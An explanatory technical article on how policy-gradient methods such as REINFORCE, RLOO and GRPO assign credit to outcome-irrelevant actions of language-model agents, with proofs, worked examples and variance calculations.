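# Why actions that do not affect the outcome still drift under policy-gradient training

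## How one score for a whole episode changes every action in it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and a training program changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this by directly adjusting the probabilities of the model's actions. Developers now use them to turn language models into agents, which carry out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results before choosing what to do next. Usually the score comes once, at the end, and the method applies it to every step. The update therefore also changes the probabilities of steps that did not affect the result. Drift is the accumulation of these changes over a training run.

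*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) defines a policy as a mapping from the model's current input to an action. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its next action, given everything so far. An episode is one complete attempt at a task (many papers write "trajectory" or "rollout"), and its length T is the number of actions in it. A reward is one piece of numerical feedback, and the return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. When tests on the finished program are the only feedback, the return is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

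*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two conventions for what counts as one action, which can be either a single token (the word fragment a language model produces at each step) or a whole turn, such as a message with a command in it. Either definition works here because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the methods below use logarithms, which turn that product into a sum.

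A language model first gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With only two options, the probabilities depend only on z, the first option's logit minus the second's, and the first option has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of about −2.2 gives 10%.

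### The REINFORCE update

Group-based methods for language models descend from REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After an attempt, the trainer changes each weight w of the network by

Δw = α · (R − b) · e, where e = ∂ ln π(a) / ∂w

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size. R is the return, and b is the baseline, a number to compare it with, such as the average return on similar attempts. R − b is the advantage. The last factor, e, is the score function (Williams's term was "characteristic eligibility"), the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. It points in the direction that makes that action more likely. A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did,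 and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula contains no term for why the return was high.

For a yes-or-no choice, Williams showed that the score function with respect to the logit is y − p, where y is 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did not, and p is the probability of taking it. Taking a rare action therefore produces a large push towards it, while skipping it produces only a small push away, because the policy was already likely to skip it.

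An episode has many actions and one return. For that case Williams gave an episodic form, which adds up the score functions of all T actions and multiplies the sum by a single advantage:

Δw = α · (R − b) · (sum of eₜ over t = 1, …, T)

The advantage multiplies the whole sum of score functions, so every action in the episode gets the same multiplier and therefore the same sign. The actions still change by different amounts because each has its own score function, and an action that already had probability 99% hardly changes. Williams found the episodic version especially slow in simulations and was not surprised, since it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

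Language-model training still uses this structure. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), the training loss multiplies one advantage per sampled sequence by the sum of the log-probabilities of all its tokens. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the whole response as a single action because only complete responses earn a reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient is the same. The sum excludes text that the agent did not write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking tool output and computing the update only on the agent's own reasoning and tool calls.

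*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a dialogue model to ask clarifying questions, and notes that if an episode contains one useful question and one redundant one, both get the same advantage. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Developers accept this knowingly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding agent that summarizes its own work when a task runs long. The final reward is applied to every token the model produced, including the summaries. The engineers reason that this makes good summaries more likely, because they help the model succeed, and makes summaries that lose critical information less likely. This holds on average over many episodes, but in any one episode, a bad summary that happened to precede a pass also becomes more likely.

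The alternative to one score for the whole episode is a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each point in an episode. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method for language models, uses a critic to give each action its own advantage. As Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, methods without a critic avoid its prediction errors but no longer distinguish between the actions within an episode.

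### Baselines from a group of episodes

Without a baseline, a pass-or-fail return makes every action in a passing episode more likely and produces no update from a failing one. Williams allowed any baseline that does not depend on the action being evaluated, and reported from extensive trials that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning. The current practice is to sample a group of G episodes from the same prompt and compare their returns with one another.

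REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, compares each episode with the rest of its group. The advantage of episode i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (mean return of the other G − 1 episodes)

Leaving an episode's own return out of the baseline keeps the baseline independent of that episode's actions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true gradient.

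Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the mean of the entire group and then divides by the spread:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean return of all G episodes) / (standard deviation of the G returns)

Including the episode's own return in the mean does little harm. It shrinks the RLOO advantage by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, which a slightly larger learning rate would undo. No single change to the learning rate can undo the division by the standard deviation of the group's returns, because that divisor depends on which episodes the trainer drew. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division, and so does Cursor. GRPO also uses clipping from PPO, which stops an update once an action's probability has changed by more than a set ratio.

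In a group of eight episodes where two pass, RLOO gives each passing episode an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failing one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. In GRPO, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing episode gets 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Both methods give every action in an episode that episode's advantage.

If every episode in the group has the same return, the advantages are all zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group and its irrelevant actions don't drift. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G episodes on a task with success rate p. With groups of four, this happens in one group in eight when the agent passes half the time and in about two in three when it passes 90% of the time.

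### How common the method is for agents

Training without a critic has become the norm among developers who publish their methods. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. This is a judgment from within the field rather than a count, but the published settings are consistent with it.

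Group sizes for agents are small because each episode takes many calls to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 4 to 8 as typical, and *When to Ask, When to Answer* uses 4. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, samples 16 episodes per prompt, as do Wei and colleagues for command-line agents. *Knowledge in the Harness* samples 16 episodes for tasks the agent has recently failed every time, 8 for tasks with mixed results and 5 for tasks where it has always succeeded.

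A single score often covers a long episode. Zhang's survey puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering setup that averages about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The command-line agents of Wei and colleagues averaged 26 to 30 turns, and Cursor mentions tasks on which its agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Even without tools, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allowed single responses of up to 118,000 tokens for competitive programming, each with one strict pass-or-fail reward.

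Most published work in 2026 trains agents on groups of episodes, but there is at least one prominent exception. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) object that a group must wait for its slowest episode, and by then the policy has changed. They instead sample one episode per prompt and bring back the critic. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method in its agent training.

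### One update by hand

For example, a coding agent might be trained to repair a faulty program, and 10% of the time its first action is to save a backup copy of its working folder. The return is only the result of tests on the repaired program, pass or fail, and the tests never open the copy. If saving the copy also has no effect on how well the agent works afterwards, the pass rate is the same with or without it. Whether to save the copy is then an outcome-irrelevant decision, meaning that all its options give the same distribution of the return under the current policy. Real training setups can break this condition in small ways. Cursor, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of tool calls, and under such a rule an unneeded backup would lower the return.

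Suppose the trainer samples two episodes, one that passes and one that fails. RLOO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. (GRPO gives the same numbers here, since the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.) Suppose also that the agent saved a copy only in the passing episode.

In the passing episode, the score function for the backup is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and multiplying it by the advantage of +1 leaves it at 0.9. In the failing episode, it is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, and multiplying it by the advantage of −1 gives +0.1. Both episodes therefore make a backup more likely, the failing one because the agent skipped the backup and failed. The average of the two contributions is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.2, the logit rises by 0.1 and the probability of a backup goes from 10% to 10.9%.

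A different draw would have given a different result. The four possible cases, with their frequencies among pairs that contain one pass and one fail, are these:

| Backup in the passing episode | Backup in the failing episode | Change in logit | New probability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | +0.1 | 10.9% | 9% |
| no | yes | −0.1 | 9.1% | 9% |
| yes | yes | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| no | no | 0 | 10% | 81% |

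The example's learning rate is far larger than the one in a million that *ToolAnchor* uses, but the two are not comparable because the trainer in the example adjusts the logit directly. In a real network, billions of shared weights produce the logit, and changing them can shift other choices too.

The average change over the four cases is zero, because the first two are equally frequent and cancel. The action's expected credit is this average change in its logit, taken over all the samples the trainer could have drawn. The action's probability averages very slightly more than 10%, because the softmax function is curved.

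Reading the error log, by contrast, does help. Suppose the agent also does this in 10% of episodes overall, but in 15% of those that pass and 5% of those that fail. The possible updates are still up by 0.1, down by 0.1, or nothing, as in the table, but their frequencies differ. The upward update now occurs in 14.25% of pairs and the downward one in 4.25%, so the expected credit is +0.01 per update. You can't tell the useful action from the useless one by looking at a single update, and each nonzero update is ten times as large as the useful action's average.

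Williams's theorems show that if all weights have the same learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected return, in both the simple and episodic forms. They don't guarantee this for the update from a particular sample, and every update in training is of that kind. After the draw worked out above, the next pair of episodes comes from a policy that saves a backup 10.9% of the time.

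## Why an action that does not affect the outcome gets zero expected credit

In the worked example, the backup's average change was zero, and it would have been zero with any other pass rate, group size or starting probability. This follows from two facts: the probabilities of the options at any choice add up to one, and the average return is the same whichever option the agent takes. The second fact must first be stated exactly, because "does not affect the outcome" can mean more than one thing.

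### An exact definition

Pick a point in an episode and call everything before it the history h: the prompt, the agent's earlier actions and the tool output it has read. The agent takes option a with probability π(a | h) and carries on under the same policy until the episode ends with return R. The decision at h is outcome-irrelevant if

P(R = r | h, a) = P(R = r | h)

for every option a that the policy might take and every value r that the return might have. The left side is the probability of the return r after option a. The right side is the same probability when the agent chooses as it usually does. Both sides average over everything that happens later, including the agent's own later actions, so an option may change the rest of the episode a good deal and still be irrelevant. Saving a copy takes time and disk space, for instance, and neither counts unless it changes the pass rate.

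The condition is often easier to check in reverse. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, ask how probable an action was, given the return that followed it. For an irrelevant action, this hindsight probability equals the policy's ordinary probability. The agent in the example saves a backup in 10% of all episodes, and also in 10% of those that pass. It reads the error log in 10% of all episodes but in 15% of those that pass. From the two probabilities, Harutyunyan and colleagues compute how much of the return to credit to the action:

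c = 1 − (ordinary probability) / (hindsight probability)

For the backup, c is 0. For the log, c is 1 − 0.10/0.15 = 1/3 in an episode that passes. The example's figures imply that the pass rate is 50% across all episodes and 75% across episodes in which the agent reads the log. A third of 75% is 25 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two pass rates.

With a pass-or-fail score, the average return is the pass rate, which determines the whole distribution, so options with equal averages have equal distributions. With a graded score, two options can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose the return is the share of ten tests that the repaired program passes. A cautious repair always passes one test. A complete rewrite passes all ten tests one time in ten and none otherwise. Both options average 0.1, so neither has an advantage.

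*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) proposes a measure that captures this difference. It compares the distribution of returns after an action with the distribution under the agent's usual mix of actions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over the actions, this divergence equals the information that the agent's choice carries about the return. If the agent picks the cautious repair and the rewrite equally often, that is one bit, since the score is enough to tell which one it picked. The choice of whether to read the log carries about 0.02 bits, and the choice of whether to save a backup carries none.

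The definition above requires equal distributions of returns, but the basic proof needs only equal averages. The stricter condition matters only for methods such as GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the returns.

### The proof

The probabilities of the options at h add up to one:

Σₐ π(a | h) = 1

This holds for any setting of the network's weights. If a single weight w changes slightly, some options gain probability and others lose it, and the gains and losses cancel:

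Σₐ ∂π(a | h)/∂w = 0

The score function e(a) is the derivative of ln π(a | h), and the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Multiplying e(a) by π(a | h) therefore gives back ∂π(a | h)/∂w. So the average of the score function, over the choices that the policy itself makes, is

Σₐ π(a | h) · e(a) = Σₐ ∂π(a | h)/∂w = 0

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these steps for a general agent. *KL for a KL* (2026) uses the same identity for a language model, where the sum is over every possible next token.

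Now bring in the return. Let Q(a) be the average return after option a. The decision's average contribution to the update of w is

Σₐ π(a | h) · Q(a) · e(a)

If every option has the same average return q, that number moves outside the sum:

q · Σₐ π(a | h) · e(a) = q · 0 = 0

The same conclusion follows from Williams's result that the average update follows the gradient of the expected return. Moving probability between options with the same average return does not change the expected return, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

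In terms of logits, the proof is shorter still. An option with probability p has a score function of 1 − p when the agent takes it and −p when it does not, which averages to p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, also derives the average change for options that do matter. For a learning rate of 1, the expected change in the logit of option i is

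gᵢ = pᵢ · (Q(i) − average return at this point)

For reading the log, this is 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.025, or 0.005 per update at the example's learning rate of 0.2. That is half of the earlier +0.01 because the earlier figure covered only pairs with one pass and one fail. The other half of pairs have equal returns and produce no update.

The proof extends to episodes with many decisions because the update is a sum over decisions, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the multi-step case by holding the history fixed, averaging over the next action, and then averaging over histories. If the average over actions is zero for every history, the average over histories is also zero. Rewards that the agent earned before the decision are part of the history, so they are the same for every option and factor out along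 with q.

### Why a winning episode does not raise everything in it

A common complaint about these methods is that a winning episode makes every action in it more likely, including wasted steps. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made it in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The complaint seems to contradict the proof, because backups should become more common if some winning episodes contain them and no failing episode counts against them.

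In the simplest version of the training rule, the return is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with no baseline, so failing episodes change nothing. In a passing episode, the agent has saved a backup with probability 0.1, and the logit then changes by +0.9 times the learning rate. With probability 0.9 it has not saved one, and the logit changes by −0.1 times the learning rate. In units of the learning rate, the average change is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

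The objection is right about any one episode: the update does make each action the agent took more likely. But leaving out the backup is also something the agent did, in nine passing episodes out of ten, and making that more likely makes the backup less likely. Here are the totals over 1,000 passing episodes, with the log for comparison:

| Action | Episodes with it | Episodes without it | Upward changes | Downward changes | Net |
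|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a backup | 100 | 900 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 0 |
| Reading the error log | 150 | 850 | 150 × 0.9 = 135 | 850 × 0.1 = 85 | +50 |

An action gains probability on average only if it appears in passing episodes more often than the policy would produce it anyway. The net gain of 50 in the log is 0.05 per passing episode. Half of all episodes pass, so the gain is 0.025 per episode overall, which matches the formula.

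The expected credit is zero at any backup probability, not just 10%. If chance has already made the backup more common, the next update is not expected to push its probability further up or back down.

### Baselines

Subtracting a baseline b from the return adds one term to the decision's average contribution, and that term is

−b · Σₐ π(a | h) · e(a) = −b · 0 = 0

The baseline must not depend on the action, because otherwise it could not be factored out of the sum. Subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected credit of every action unchanged, whether or not the action affects the outcome. For example, with a baseline of 0.5, passing episodes contribute 0.0125 to the credit for reading the log, half of the earlier 0.025. Failing episodes contribute the other 0.0125. The agent reads the log in only 5% of them, which is below its overall rate, and multiplying this shortfall by their negative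 advantage gives a positive contribution.

A critic's prediction meets the condition because it depends only on the history. The baseline may also be random, as long as it is independent of the action given the history. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) contains a proof of this case. The average baseline at that history then replaces b in the calculation.

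The leave-one-out mean in RLOO is a baseline of this kind because the trainer samples the other episodes independently from the same prompt, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*.

Some baselines that depend on the action also leave the average gradient unchanged. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove this for a baseline equal to the return multiplied by the action's ordinary probability and divided by its hindsight probability. For an irrelevant action, the two probabilities are equal, so the baseline equals the return and the advantage is zero in every episode. An agent trained this way would have no drift from such actions. However, a second model has to learn the hindsight probabilities from experience, and any error in them gives irrelevant actions nonzero advantages again. Harutyunyan and colleagues demonstrated the method on small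 diagnostic tasks. RLOO and GRPO don't use hindsight probabilities, and they give irrelevant actions zero credit only on average.

### GRPO's advantages

GRPO breaks the rule about baselines because the mean it subtracts includes the episode's own return. This does no harm in Dr. GRPO, whose update is a fixed multiple of the RLOO update, so the expected credit is still zero. Standard GRPO needs a different argument because it divides by a standard deviation that varies from group to group.

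The argument uses independence. GRPO computes an episode's advantage A from the G returns in the group and from nothing else. If the decision is outcome-irrelevant, the agent's choice is independent of the return of its own episode. It is independent of the other returns as well, since they come from separate episodes. The choice is therefore independent of the advantage, and for independent quantities the average of a product is the product of the averages:

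E[A · e | h] = E[A | h] · E[e | h] = E[A | h] · 0 = 0

This works for any formula that computes advantages from the returns alone, however complicated.

Under GRPO, equal average returns do not guarantee zero expected advantage. Suppose a group of two contains the cautious repair, which always scores 0.1, and the rewrite, which scores 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The repair scores higher 90% of the time. RLOO gives it an advantage of +0.1 in those cases and −0.9 in the rest, which averages to zero. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two the higher score always gets +1 and the lower gets −1. The repair's average advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and GRPO would train the agent to prefer it even though both options have the same average score. This cannot happen with a pass-or-fail score, because equal averages then imply equal distributions.

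The advantages in a group also add up to zero. In the group of eight with two passes, two advantages of 1.73 balance six of −0.58. If all eight agents begin by saving a backup, their score functions for that first action are identical, so the eight changes cancel exactly within that sample.

Han and Hu explain why a group baseline is useful by treating the average update as a covariance between the return and the score function, which measures how far the two vary together. Computing a covariance requires subtracting the mean from only one of the two quantities. The proof above relied on the score function having a mean of zero, and a group baseline subtracts the mean from the return as well. Subtracting it helps in practice because developers often generate episodes with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same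 token, so the score function's mean may not be exactly zero.

Suppose the agent saves a backup 11% of the time, but the training program uses a probability of 10%. The average score function is then 0.11 × 0.9 − 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.01 instead of zero. With raw returns and no correction for the mismatch, each passing episode would push the agent toward saving a backup by 0.01 on average. Group advantages sum to zero, so this effect cancels on average, at least for a first action, where all episodes share the same history. Later in the episode, the histories differ and the effect need not cancel.

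### A whole training run with exact gradients

The proof so far covers one update at a time. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) follow an irrelevant preference through an entire training run, in a model simple enough to solve. Instead of sampling actions, they apply the exact gradient, which sums over every possible answer, weighted by its probability.

They study wording, and compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a teacher's answers. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, so they earn the same reward when the reward is for correctness.

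The model replies to each prompt with one token. There are two possible answers and M tokens for each, which stand for M wordings. A prompt is a vector of numbers x, and the correct answer depends on which side of a fixed boundary x lies. Any wording of the correct answer earns 1, and any wording of the wrong one earns 0. Each token a has its own vector of weights, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with x. For a learning rate η, the exact reinforcement update is

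change in weights of a = η · π(a | x) · (R(a, x) − average reward on x) · x

Apart from the factor x, this is the formula for gᵢ given above.

All wordings of the same answer earn the same reward. If they also start with the same weights, they have the same probability on every prompt. Nothing else in the formula can differ between them, so their weights change by the same amount and stay equal. The same is true at every later step, so reinforcement with exact gradients never creates a preference among equally correct wordings.

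The equal start is essential because the update scales with the token's probability. If one correct wording were twice as common as another, it would get twice the increase as long as the model gave wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof. In this model, the choice of token also determines whether the answer is right, so the decision as a whole affects the outcome.

Supervised fine-tuning behaves differently even when every demonstration is correct. Its update is

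change in weights of a = η · (1 if the teacher used a, otherwise 0, minus π(a | x)) · x

From the same neutral start, a wording's preference weights move on average in proportion to the teacher's rate of using it minus 1/M. With six wordings (M = 6), this difference is 1/2 − 1/6 = +1/3 for a wording the teacher uses half the time and −1/6 for one it never uses. Because these are average changes, more data does not remove them.

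Preferences among wordings can cause wrong answers, because the model outputs whichever token has the highest logit. If training strongly favours one wording of answer A, that token can outscore every wording of answer B on prompts where B is correct. Liang and colleagues prove that this happens under stated conditions. In their setup, supervised fine-tuning and exact reinforcement both start from a model that makes no errors on a first task and has no preference among wordings. Both then train on a second task with the same rule for correctness. The second task's prompts must have a nonzero average, and its teacher must favour particular wordings more strongly for one answer than for the other. Supervised fine-tuning then produces errors on both tasks, at least for a time, while exact reinforcement keeps the error at zero on both.

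One case, computed in full, has two wordings per answer and a teacher that splits them 50–50 for one answer and 99–1 for the other. Under supervised fine-tuning, the error rose from zero to about 13% on the old task and 19% on the new one, then fell below 2% on both as the model became more certain of the right answer. Under reinforcement, the model made no errors at any stage.

A larger simulation ran through eight tasks in sequence, with six wordings per answer and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5. When each update averaged over 10,000 fresh prompts, reinforcement learning made no errors and forgot no earlier tasks at any learning rate, while supervised fine-tuning made errors and forgot earlier tasks at every learning rate. With only 25 prompts per task, sampling noise raised reinforcement learning's error too, but supervised fine-tuning still had a higher error at every learning rate.

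Two further experiments give evidence about the cause. When the teachers had no favourite wordings, the gap between the methods disappeared in the runs that averaged over many prompts. The second experiment corrupted the rewards used for reinforcement. Flipping all tokens' rewards together kept the wordings exactly balanced, even though the model sometimes learned from wrong scores. Flipping each token's reward separately unbalanced them, because the reward on a given prompt then depended on the wording. The wordings can therefore stay balanced under an inaccurate reward, provided it is equally inaccurate for all the options.

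These simulations use the same small model as the theorems. They confirm the algebra and show how large the effects can be, but they are not evidence about full language models, which produce long answers and learn their own representation of the prompt. The forgetting theorem also assumes normally distributed prompts, while the result about wordings holds for any distribution.

### What the zero leaves open

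The proof covers the contribution of a single decision, but decisions share weights, so updates from other decisions can change the probability of this one. A coding agent might also train on tasks where it sometimes deletes files by mistake and a backup lets it finish the task. This training makes backups more common because they help there, and the habit may carry over to tasks where a backup doesn't affect the outcome. The probability of a backup on these tasks would then rise steadily, even though the decision's own expected credit is zero.

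Whether an action is irrelevant also depends on the current policy. The backup makes no difference now because the agent never opens the copy. If the agent later learns to restore files from it, episodes with a backup will pass more often, and the decision to make one will get positive credit. A precaution can also become irrelevant when the agent stops making the mistakes it used to catch. Some actions, such as writing down a plan, matter only because they change what the agent does later. The definition counts these as relevant whenever they change the distribution of the return.

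The credit is zero only on average. In the model of Liang and colleagues, if the gradient is estimated from a single sampled answer instead of computed exactly, the first rewarded answer's wording becomes more likely than the others.

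## How much a small group moves such an action in one update

In the two-episode example, the backup's logit moved up or down by 0.1 in 18% of draws and did not change in the rest. With larger groups, the change can take more values. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, summarizes their spread in one number. For an irrelevant action, the mean change is zero, so the variance is the average squared change.

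### The variance of one update

Take a decision with two options at the very start of an episode, so that all G episodes in a group face it with the same history. Let yᵢ be 1 if the agent saves a backup in episode i and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of a backup. The trainer averages the episodes' contributions, so the logit changes by

Δz = (α / G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · (yᵢ − p)

In any group with at least one pass and one fail, GRPO's advantages add up to zero, because the trainer subtracts the mean. Their squares add up to G, because it then divides by the standard deviation. Since the advantages add up to zero, the p drops out:

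Δz = (α / G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · yᵢ

Now hold the returns fixed. An irrelevant action is independent of them, so each yᵢ is still 1 with probability p, whatever the other episodes contain, and has variance p(1 − p). Multiplying yᵢ by Aᵢ multiplies its variance by Aᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up:

Var(Δz) = (α² / G²) · p(1 − p) · Σᵢ Aᵢ² = α² · p(1 − p) / G

With α = 0.2, p = 0.1 and G = 2 this is 0.0018, which matches the worked example (18% of 0.1²).

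When a group has mixed results, the variance does not depend on the number of passes. A group of eight with one pass has the same variance as a group of eight with four, although the noise is distributed differently. Groups whose returns are all equal contribute nothing, so the variance across all groups is the formula times the share of groups with mixed results.

The randomness comes from the rest of the episode. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits an episode's advantage into hypothetical contributions from each token and concludes that the update for a token with little influence depends mostly on the other tokens' contributions. The backup's own contribution is zero, so its update depends entirely on those of the other tokens.

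The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the typical size of a change. For p = 0.1 and groups with mixed results, in units of the learning rate:

| Group size | Variance, one prompt | Typical change, one prompt | Typical change, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 0.0056 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 64 | 0.0014 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |

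Increasing the group size from 2 episodes to 64 reduces the typical change by a factor of less than six. An action with p = 0.5 moves more, by 0.18 in a group of eight, because the agent's choice varies more from episode to episode.

The last column is closer to practice. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one update typically covers a few tens to a few hundred prompts. In the favourable case, B prompts share a single logit for the backup, and the variance falls by a further factor of B. If each prompt had its own logit, the other prompts would only scale down that logit's whole update, shrinking the noise and anything useful by the same factor. Real networks are somewhere between these two cases.

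Training on random rewards comes close to a direct test, because no action affects a reward that doesn't depend on the response. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model by fair coin flip. When they cut the group size from 16 to 8, most runs still improved, but learning became more variable and less stable. The formula predicts typical changes 1.4 times as large with groups of 8. The experiment is consistent with the formula but doesn't really test it, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the probabilities of individual actions, and they attributed the instability to groups whose random rewards happened to contradict the correct answers.

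### One pass in a group of eight

Suppose the task is hard and only one of eight episodes passes. Its advantage is √7 = 2.65, and each failing episode gets −1/√7 = −0.38. With the backup at 10%, the possible changes are these:

| Episodes with a backup | Probability | Change in logit, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 0 |
| Only the passing one | 4.8% | +0.33 |
| Only one failing one | 33.5% | −0.047 |
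| The passing one and some failing ones | 5.2% | +0.27 on average |
| Two or more failing ones, not the passing one | 13.5% | −0.10 on average |

The second and third rows cancel exactly, because a backup that occurs in only one episode is seven times as likely to be in a failing episode as in the passing one, but moves the logit a seventh as much when it is. The last two rows also cancel each other.

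About 47% of such groups make the backup slightly less likely, and 10% make it considerably more likely. At the earlier learning rate of 0.2, a lone backup raises the probability from 10% to 10.6% if it occurs in the passing episode and lowers it to 9.9% if it occurs in a failing one. Seven eighths of the variance comes from the single passing episode.

On an easy task, where seven of eight episodes pass, the signs reverse. If a backup appears only in the failing episode, its logit falls by 0.33 times the learning rate, and if it appears only in one passing episode, its logit rises by 0.047 times the learning rate. The logit of a rare action therefore often rises slightly and occasionally falls by a larger amount.

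In general, for a group with n passes, the skew has the sign of

(1 − 2p) · (G − 2n)

Positive skew means the action's probability has rare large rises and frequent small falls. The skew is zero when half the episodes pass or when the two options are equally likely. The sign flips for an action the agent nearly always takes, because skipping it is the rare event. For example, if a policy usually saves a backup, the probability of saving one will have frequent small rises and an occasional large fall on hard tasks.

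The mean change is zero in all these cases. But someone who watched only a few updates on hard tasks would most likely see an unneeded action become slightly less likely, and might mistake this for the effect of a correct penalty.

### Rare passes and lucky guesses

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, examine the large advantage that GRPO gives to a rare pass. With n passes in a group of G, each passing episode gets

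A = √((G − n) / n)

In a group of 16, the normalized advantage of a passing episode is 1 when half the episodes pass and 3.87 when only one does. Clipping does little to limit the resulting update, as Wang and colleagues point out, because it does not cap the advantage itself. On the first gradient step after sampling, the action's probability has not changed yet, so the full advantage applies.

In a larger group, a single passing episode gets a larger advantage, but the update averages over more episodes. If only the passing episode contains a backup, the backup logit rises by √(G − 1)/G times the learning rate, where G is the group size. This multiplier is 0.33 for a group of eight, 0.24 for 16 and 0.12 for 64.

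Amplifying rare passes can be useful. If the agent solved a hard problem through a line of reasoning it seldom finds, a strong push towards that reasoning is what the developer wants. The trouble is that the same push follows a guess. Wang and colleagues write the pass rate as

pass rate = r + (1 − r) · g

where r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and g the probability of hitting it some other way. On a question with four options, g is about 1/4. If reasoning succeeds 10% of the time, the pass rate is 32.5%, and fewer than a third of the passes come from reasoning. Even a group of 16 pure guessers contains exactly one pass about 5% of the time, and that guess gets the full 3.87.

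When the agent guesses, whatever it wrote beforehand had no effect on the result, so every step of that text is, like the backup, an action that does not affect the outcome. Search agents have a similar problem, since many search paths, including ones with redundant queries, end at the same answer. Guessing can also work on problems that are not multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the answers in a standard training set of about 7,400 competition problems were whole numbers from −10 to 10. A model that always answered "2" would be right 2.7% of the time.

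On average, GRPO should not teach models to guess, although some argue that it does, so long as reasoning passes more often than guessing. The decision to guess then has negative expected credit, and the useless text before a guess has zero expected credit. Lucky guesses certainly add noise, which arrives in large jumps on hard problems.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives each passing episode an advantage of 1 and each failing one −n/(G − n), where n is the number of passes in a group of G, so the advantages still sum to zero. Compared with GRPO, this reduces the variance of an irrelevant action's update on hard tasks but increases it on easy ones. With one pass in eight, the squared advantages add up to 8/7 instead of 8, so the variance is a seventh of GRPO's. With seven passes in eight, the single failure gets −7 and the squares add up to 56, so the variance is seven times GRPO's.

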